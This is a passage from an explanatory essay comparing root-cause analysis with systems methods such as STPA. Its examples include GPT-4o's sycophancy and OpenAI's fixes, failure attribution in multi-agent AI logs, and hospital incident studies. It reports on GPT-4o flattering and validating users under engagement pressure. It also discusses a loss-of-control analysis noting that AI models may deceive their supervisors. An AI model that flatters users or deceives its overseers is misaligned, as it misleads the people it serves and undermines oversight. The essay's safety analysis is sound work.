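OpenAI addressed more than one root cause. For releases, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when ratings looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add sycophancy to its release tests, and to consider an extra test phase with volunteers. For training, it had promised in its first explanation to refine its techniques and to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses. It also wrote that it would announce even subtle changes, after previously telling people too little about them. But OpenAI did not propose in either explanation to change the use of return rates as a measure of success.

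Later events give some support to both approaches. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, so a better model reduced the problem while the commercial pressures remained. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

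Users also pushed for the old behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and retired it in February 2026. By then a California judge had ordered the consolidation of 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The lawsuits concern much more than the version OpenAI withdrew after a few days, so they are poor evidence of how much harm the April update did. The backlash is better evidence for the systems analysis because it shows that the pressure towards an agreeable chatbot came from users as well as from a reward signal, though it doesn't show that this pressure caused another bad release.

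### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

Someone who favours root causes might answer that the GPT-4o case is unusually hard to analyse because it involves managers' motives and unpublished training data. Software made of several AI agents is a clearer test, because the agents take turns, a log records every action, and the task has a correct answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the counterfactual test into a formal definition. They take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it so that it is correct too. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was a *decisive error*. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is decisive if:

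Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

When correcting any one of several mistakes would have prevented the failure, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Suppose three agents book a trip. The planner writes down the wrong month, the searcher finds flights for that month, and the checker approves them. Correcting either the planner's mistake or the checker's would save the trip, so they would choose the planner's. But planners will always make some mistakes, and the checker is there to catch them, so the developer might do better to repair the checker.

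Read literally, the definition favours the first mistake of any kind, because correcting it and everything after it would make almost any solvable task succeed. The experts who labelled the runs instead judged which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure. Three of them spent about 84 hours on 184 failures from 127 systems. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their cases, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed.

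Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same errors, mostly using GPT-4o. In 2025, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 21% and 12% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful across many runs of one system, where they all correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

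Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 on the same collection. The best scores for identifying the exact step were 52% on short logs and 39% on long ones, compared with about 26% (GPT-4o) and 14% (OpenAI's reasoning model o1) in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the newer percentages appear to come from a selection of about 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes the score by more than three percentage points. Identifying the step is still harder than identifying the agent, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found across the methods it compared.

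Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contains information missing from their answers. When asked directly, one 7-billion-parameter model named the right step in at most 14% of short logs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity picked the right step in 48%. The classifier learned from the experts' labels, so its score measures how well it reproduces those labels, which may themselves be open to dispute.

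*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that more than one step can reasonably be blamed for the same failure. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, with no requirement to agree. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert counted the agents' early attempt to write code as the error because they should have searched the web first, while another thought that starting with code was reasonable. The paper blames the low scores of 2025 largely on tests that accepted one answer and marked other reasonable answers wrong. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different judgements.

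Three annotators are too few to establish how often specialists disagree in general, and disagreement could also mean that one of them was mistaken. But other researchers have begun to allow for disagreement. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer collection, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers, while In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with the faults that all the experts marked.

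With a log, there is also no dispute about where the analysis should stop, because the analyst can't go back past the first entry. This is convenient for debugging, but it means the analysis can't produce findings about the developer who gave the checker no calendar or the manager who wanted the product out by Friday.

Public incident reports have a similar limit. *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, a 2024 course project by Mylius, proposed having language models read reports of AI incidents and infer possible causes with tools from other areas of engineering. This could reveal patterns across far more incidents than a team could study by hand, but the inferred causes may lean towards what journalists could observe. Mylius later wrote *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which presents STPA, a systems method, as a way to fill gaps left by root-cause analysis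 and other traditional techniques.

### Is the contrast a caricature?

An experienced investigator could object that this comparison is unfair to root-cause analysis, which was always supposed to find problems in the system. Ohno's example goes past the fuse, which a hurried mechanic would have replaced, to a missing strainer. Ezell and colleagues describe investigations in aviation, healthcare and industry that look for root causes and for patterns across many accidents. Sidhu and colleagues assume that finding the root causes of an AI incident requires information about the organisation as well as the technology.

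The complaint is largely right about the method as written. The five whys can lead to an answer about incentives, and a fault tree can include a manager's decision, as the one for GPT-4o does. In its second explanation, OpenAI got to its own release rules by asking ordinary questions about what went wrong. Anyone who argues for systems thinking by assuming that root-cause analysts look only for broken parts is criticizing a weak version of the method.

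In practice, investigators may be under pressure to stop early. The form may have only one box for the root cause, the deadline may be close, and asking "why" again may lead to the investigator's own director. It is more comfortable to stop at "the reward signal was too strong", which an engineer can fix that afternoon, than at "we judged the product by how often people came back". These pressures aren't flaws in the written method, but the method gives the investigator no reason to continue once she has a cause that passes the test. Research on how often investigators stop too early comes mainly from hospitals.

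A systems analysis can also be done badly. A team could draw a polished diagram, write "weak safety culture" beside the top box, and recommend more communication. Comparing the best systems analyses with the worst root-cause analyses would be misleading, and so would the reverse.

The two methods differ somewhat even when both are done well. In a root-cause analysis, the investigator works back from the failure through things that went wrong. Users' ratings and the trial did not go wrong in April 2025, so she has no particular reason to examine them. An analyst tracing feedback examines every source of information that managers relied on, including those that worked, so she is more likely to notice that two of them measured the same thing. A good root-cause analyst might notice this too, but more because of her experience than because of the procedure.

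### When one root cause is enough

Some systems thinkers go further and reject the idea of a single root cause. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on loss of control over AI that shares its title with Leveson's book, claims that "There's never a single 'root cause' of a disaster." The claim is almost trivially true if it refers to everything that contributed to a disaster, because any event has many conditions, but it is too strong as advice on what to correct.

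Suppose a hospital's dosing software treats every weight as kilograms, although some nurses enter pounds. A patient who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, gets a dose meant for someone who weighs 154 kilograms. The vendor's testers missed the fault, and a busy pharmacist approved the dose. Both are contributing factors and deserve attention. But if the software requires a unit with every weight and converts it correctly, this kind of overdose stops at every hospital that uses it, no matter how busy the pharmacists are, so it is reasonable to call the missing unit the root cause.

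In fault-tree terms, a single root cause is the right answer when one event belongs to every minimal cut set and someone can dependably prevent it, which requires a correction that lasts. No one at the hospital or the vendor gains from confusing pounds with kilograms, so no one will be tempted to reintroduce that fault. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness comes close to meeting both conditions. One change by the vendor would reach every customer, but a vendor might return to predicting costs because they are easier to measure.

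In the tree for GPT-4o, the reward for good ratings is in both cut sets, so it meets the first condition for the April update. It does not meet that condition for the wider problem of flattery, because the March version was already too flattering without that reward. It is also doubtful that correcting the reward would be a lasting fix while OpenAI's managers want people to return every day and many users miss the flattering chatbot.

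## What the evidence says about the two approaches

A method that explains GPT-4o's flattery well might do badly on the next failure, so judging methods more generally means asking three separate questions: whether a method finds more of the factors behind an incident, whether different analysts who use it reach the same findings, and whether fewer incidents follow. An analyst who lists sixty factors behind a patient's death has found more than a colleague who lists ten. But if another analyst using the same method would list a different sixty, the hospital can't tell which ones to act on. And reminding staff to be careful in response to every factor would hardly make the next patient safer.

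### What hospitals recommended

Hospitals have the longest record. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root-cause analysis after the most serious events. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers 302 of these analyses, all from one 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice.

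Only 106 of the 302 analyses led to a proposed remedy. The three most common kinds of remedy made up just over half of the total.

| Remedy | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | Review the treatment of air bubbles in the blood with staff every year |
| Change of process | 19.6% | Write down how to decide whether an intensive-care patient is stable enough to go for a scan |
| Reinforcing a policy | 15.2% | Remind staff how to identify patients, after a patient received a scan meant for someone with the same surname |

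In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective, attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The hospital continued to have cases of objects left inside patients throughout the eight years, although it analysed each one.

The shares are approximate because the paper gives a total of 731 remedies in its summary but 499 in its results. The smaller number fits its average of 4.7 remedies for each of the 106 analyses.

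Kellogg and colleagues call most of these remedies weak. They rely on a ranking from safety engineering that puts removing a hazard by design above adding a physical guard, and a guard above a warning. They also cite their own earlier work, in which front-line staff and safety experts helped to judge which remedies last. The ranking is plausible, but nobody in the study measured whether training prevented fewer accidents than redesign did.

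The recurring sponges are also only limited evidence that the analyses failed, because the hospital performed 35,000 operations a year and nobody knows how many more objects surgeons would have left in patients without the analyses. The study is good evidence of what teams at one hospital recommended, and it gives some reason to doubt that the recommendations worked.

The same pattern appears in other hospitals. *Our first review*, an evaluation of root-cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, also rated most recommendations as weak, and 61% of them concerned training and education.

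### The method or its users

Weak recommendations could come from the method or from the conditions in which people use it. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that helps to separate these explanations. During a routine cataract operation, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. Investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon there chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

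The investigators had identified the second lens in the room as a factor, one the hospital could have eliminated by design. None of the actions Peerally and colleagues list would have kept that lens out of the room. A method that found more factors would not have helped much, because the hospital failed to turn this finding into a remedy.

Peerally and colleagues describe eight problems with root-cause analysis, some of which come from the method itself. The name "root-cause analysis" suggests there is one cause. Timelines and the five whys tend to produce a simple story rather than an account of how factors interact. Teams also study one incident at a time, so they may miss a weakness that shows up only across many incidents.

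Other problems come from the hospitals. Investigators have 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. They are usually local staff, whereas aviation employs specialists. They may also stop at a cause that everyone finds acceptable. Hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the resulting action plans, according to estimates that Peerally and colleagues cite. The Hong Kong evaluation also attributes problems to a lack of training in systems thinking, too few experts on the panels, and the difficulty of making large changes across an organisation.

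A hospital would keep most of these problems if it gave the same untrained staff a control structure to fill in under the same deadline. Peerally and colleagues themselves call root-cause analysis promising, and they recommend using professional investigators and studying many incidents together. Their article draws on existing research rather than new data, but it supports the complaint that critics often compare systems thinking done well with root-cause analysis done badly.

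### England changes its approach

The National Health Service in England went further and replaced the Serious Incident Framework of 2015, which recommended root-cause analysis and set thresholds for deciding which incidents needed a full investigation. *How were patient safety incidents responded to* describes the framework as partly a response to fears that reporting had become an "industry" that collected too much and did too little.

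NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) removed the category of "serious incident" and its threshold. Hospitals can now decide how much effort each incident deserves. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) directs investigators to tools that explore several interacting factors, "rather than forcing a single analytical pathway". It also tells them to consider individuals' actions in the context of the whole system.

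The change shows that a large health service lost confidence in its old policy, but it doesn't show that the new one prevents more harm. In *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 papers on how services investigate suicides among mental health patients living in the community. They found the evidence for root-cause analysis thin and contested. But they write that the new framework replaced it with a range of methods, and that nobody had yet robustly appraised the new arrangements.

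Health care staff prefer systems investigations to root-cause analysis. Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, interviewed 19 professionals at two mental health organisations in England between June 2023 and September 2024. All of them considered systems investigations more robust, and none preferred root-cause analysis. Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift* describes a similar finding by HSSIB, the national body that investigates health care safety. HSSIB also found that hospitals needed more resources to apply the framework consistently.

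An investigator's preference for a method is weak evidence that it works. She may like it because it is fairer to her colleagues, which is a real benefit but does not show that the method prevents deaths. The study did not measure incidents, its interviewees worked in or managed the safety system, and both organisations were at an early stage of the change.

Their criticisms may be more informative than their approval, because they liked the method. Some feared that investigators would overlook poor practice by an individual, which one called "missing the bad apple". Some thought that blame had moved from front-line staff to middle managers. One said that senior executives resisted broad recommendations but would have accepted individual supervision for a nurse. Kellogg and colleagues had found the same kind of remedy a decade earlier, so a new method does not by itself stop an organisation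 from choosing the old remedies. One interviewee still called incident investigation an "industry", years after the 2015 policy that was meant to curb it.

Discontent with the older method extends beyond England. For *Investigating the investigations* (2026), Brunton and Lawn interviewed 15 senior leaders of public health services for about 30 minutes each. The leaders worked in four Australian states and territories, where root-cause analysis is the main method. They described the same problem returning within six months, recommendations that one of them couldn't understand, and nobody checking later whether a recommendation had made a difference.

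The leaders also described the cost. One mentioned a 90-minute meeting of about 12 people, including five psychiatrists, and another put a consultant's time at $500 an hour. At that rate, the psychiatrists alone would cost $3,750 for one meeting. The leaders still valued the investigations, partly for reassuring families and boards that the organisation had done something. This helps to explain how a method can stay in use for decades without good evidence that it prevents accidents.

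The study does not compare methods. Its participants did not describe the results of using a systems method on similar incidents, and leaders who agreed to be interviewed may have been more dissatisfied than others.

### Why fewer incidents are hard to show

Kellogg and colleagues wrote that no trials had examined whether root-cause analysis or its remedies work. Part of the reason is that the worst events are rare at any one hospital. Suppose that surgeons at a hospital leave an object inside four patients in an average year. The hospital adopts a new method of investigation, and the next year there are only two cases. If the underlying risk had not changed at all, and the events were independent, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be:

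P(0, 1 or 2) = e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24

The hospital would see such an improvement by luck in about one year out of four. Across fifty similar hospitals, a fall from 200 cases to 100 could hardly be luck. But it could have another cause, such as a new device for detecting sponges, so researchers would need to compare hospitals that had changed their method with hospitals that had not. England had little time for such a comparison. Clinical Services Journal's *New Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) published* reports that every organisation was expected to move to the new framework by autumn 2023.

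Better recording could also hide an improvement in safety, because staff who are less afraid of blame may report more incidents even while patients suffer fewer. Events that are hard to conceal, such as a second operation to remove a sponge, would therefore be a better measure than reports.

### Does a systems method find more?

*It's time to step it up* (Wiig, Braithwaite and Clay-Williams, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Canham and colleagues, which compared a root-cause analysis of an insulin overdose that followed a prescribing error with a STAMP-based investigation of the same incident. The STAMP investigation gave a richer picture and focused on the system's stakeholders and design, while the root-cause analysis led to preventive actions aimed more at individuals.

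This fits the claim that an analyst who maps control and feedback will look at more of the system. But it is only one incident, and a fuller account isn't necessarily more accurate. Nobody could check the two analyses against an independent list of the factors that mattered.

A comparison using a railway accident gave a less one-sided result. In 2007, a passenger train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England after a set of points failed, and one passenger died. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (2014), Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and a method that Australian transport investigators had developed from Reason's Swiss cheese model. They concluded that all three could support a systems approach. STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly, while the other two presented their findings more concisely.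 An investigator who needs to give a minister a brief explanation might therefore reasonably choose a method that Kroll and colleagues would call outdated.

The Grayrigg study compared three methods for tracing organisational factors, none of which was a five-whys analysis, so it provides little evidence about how a systems method compares with ordinary root-cause analysis. It suggests that the analyst's skill and aims may matter as much as the choice of diagram, since an older model was compatible with a broad investigation.

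### Would another analyst agree?

Liepelt and Kirchhoff (2025), in *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, say that any such method should be reliable, meaning that it produces consistent results whoever applies it, and valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. They note that hospitals vary considerably in how they carry out root-cause analysis. The Norwegian hospital where they interviewed nine managers conducted only two to four analyses a year, with a different team each time, so its staff had little chance to become consistent.

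Systems methods also have this problem. In a 2022 study, Adam Hulme and colleagues tested STPA and two other systems methods for identifying risks. They examined whether analysts got the same result when they repeated an analysis, and how closely the results matched a reference analysis. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks. But reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Analysts should agree more with their own earlier results than with other people's, so weak reliability on this test suggests that agreement between teams may also be poor.

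The longest list of hazards may not be the best. In an invented example, experts agree on a reference list of 40 hazards in a hospital's triage system, and two analysts then examine the system separately.

| | Hazards listed | Also on the experts' list | Share of experts' hazards found | Share of own list not on experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 60 | 28 | 70% | 53% |
| Second analyst | 25 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

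The first analyst found more, but over half of her hazards are not on the experts' list. Some of these may be false alarms and others real hazards that the experts missed, but the comparison doesn't show which are which. The hospital should prefer her list if it can investigate every entry, but it may do better with the second analyst's if it has time for only ten.

Analysts also disagree when they search for a single decisive cause. The experts who marked faulty steps in AI agents' logs for In and colleagues often disagreed, even though they had a complete record and a narrow question. Whichever approach is used, this is a reason to have two people analyse an important failure separately. Because both approaches have the problem, it does little to favour either one.

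### Comparisons on AI systems

The most relevant comparison for AI involves an older engineering method, *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. The analyst lists each component or step, the ways it could fail, and the effects of each failure. She usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores:

Risk priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

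The triage assistant's model might estimate a missing blood pressure badly. With invented scores of 9, 5 and 8, this failure's priority is 9 × 5 × 8 = 360. Scoring every failure this way gives the hospital a ranking, which STPA does not provide. But the scores are judgements, and the ranking is sensitive to them. A colleague who took one point off each score would get 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, which is 38% lower.

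Rismani and colleagues trace FMEA and fault trees to military and space engineering, and group them as methods that break a system into parts and treat an incident as a chain of events. In the triage case, an analyst using FMEA would probably list the bad estimate. She might not list the nurse's belief that the assistant is cautious about missing readings, because that belief had been correct for months and no component failed when the vendor's update made it wrong. A thorough analyst could add a row for it, but the procedure would not prompt her to.

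*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) applied both methods to image generators, examining how developers prepare the training data and combine the generator with other models, and how people use it. Neither method was designed to find social or ethical problems, but the analyses uncovered some, including problems that arose between development teams. This suggests that an AI company could learn something by using either method to look beyond the model. The study doesn't establish which method is better, because the researchers did both analyses themselves and didn't follow the products to see which predicted problems occurred.

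Their later work on PHASE used only STPA, and they chose systems whose developers they could work with closely. Developers who allow such access may also be unusually willing to discuss hazards.

Mylius's application of STPA to frontier AI is a little closer to a test. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Mylius found that STPA can identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. But almost any checklist might do better than an unstructured analysis, and the result doesn't show how STPA would compare with a careful fault tree.

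The loss-of-control paper, published in December 2025, acknowledges the same gap. It uses STAMP and STPA to organise the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI, and offers prompts to help safety staff look for them. It does not compare its framework with others or claim that it is the best. It also says that no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

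The paper bases its case for STPA partly on the method's record in systems without AI, citing Leveson, who developed it, and partly on an analogy between AI and people. STPA can already deal with people, who, like AI models, are hard to see inside and sometimes deceive their supervisors. It can also describe how a chief executive controls an organisation that is collectively far more capable than she is. The paper concedes that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. The analogy is a reason to try STPA on AI, but the paper leaves open whether the method would work for systems much more capable than people.

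The paper's detailed analysis is also narrower than its subject suggests. It covers only a person controlling a process that contains an AI system, while that system is in operation. It does not analyze management, regulation, groups of interacting agents, or people who deliberately undermine control. The framework would therefore need to be extended considerably to cover the Hugging Face incident.

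As of 2026, no published study appears to have compared incident counts at AI companies that use a systems method with those at companies that use root-cause analysis. The evidence on AI so far concerns what analysts can find, not how much harm they prevent.

### From hospitals and railways to AI

Some of the hospital findings should apply to AI companies because they concern organisations more than medicine. An AI company that investigates itself has the same reasons as a hospital to stop at a convenient cause. It can also find a serious problem and choose a weak remedy, such as telling users to check the answers or caseworkers to be more alert. These instructions are similar to the poster about double checks.

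The problem of many hands may be worse in AI. Peerally and colleagues point out that drug and equipment suppliers contribute to hazards that a hospital has no power to correct, so its investigators tend to make the hospital responsible for the fix instead. A hospital that buys a triage assistant likewise can retrain its nurses but not the model, so its investigators may recommend what the hospital can do rather than what would work best.

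Remedies aimed at individuals, such as training and reminders, rank as weak in hospitals because people forget, get tired and change jobs. Those reasons don't apply to repairing an AI model, which is closer to redesigning a syringe so that nurses can't attach it to the wrong tube. So the hospital evidence is no argument against fixing the model when the fault is there. But the repair is less dependable than a redesigned syringe, because the vendor's next update could undo it.

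Frequent updates also make before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. If a company reorganises its release process in March and installs a better model in April, either change could explain a fall in incidents by June. Railway investigators rarely face this difficulty because equipment such as the points at Grayrigg does not change its behaviour every few weeks. Researchers who compared methods on the Grayrigg accident also had an official report by independent investigators to work from. For an AI incident, they would often have to rely on the company's own account, and any factor the company left out would be missing from every analysis.

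In other ways, AI should be easier to study than surgery. A developer can keep an old version of a model and run the same inputs through the old and new versions, whereas nobody can repeat an operation with a different lens policy. One model may serve hundreds of organisations, so failures that are rare at each could be common enough in total to measure. The vendor of the triage assistant could give half its hospitals a retrained model, and the other half the same model with a rule that it makes no suggestion until every reading is in. It could then compare how many seriously ill patients each group rated too low.

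That trial would compare two remedies. To compare the methods that produced them, a company could give several teams the same incident files and the same amount of time, with half the teams using root-cause analysis and half using CAST. Reviewers who didn't know which method each team had used could judge the recommendations, and the company could test the best ones from each method at different customers. The teams would have to be equally well trained, because differences in training could also affect the results.
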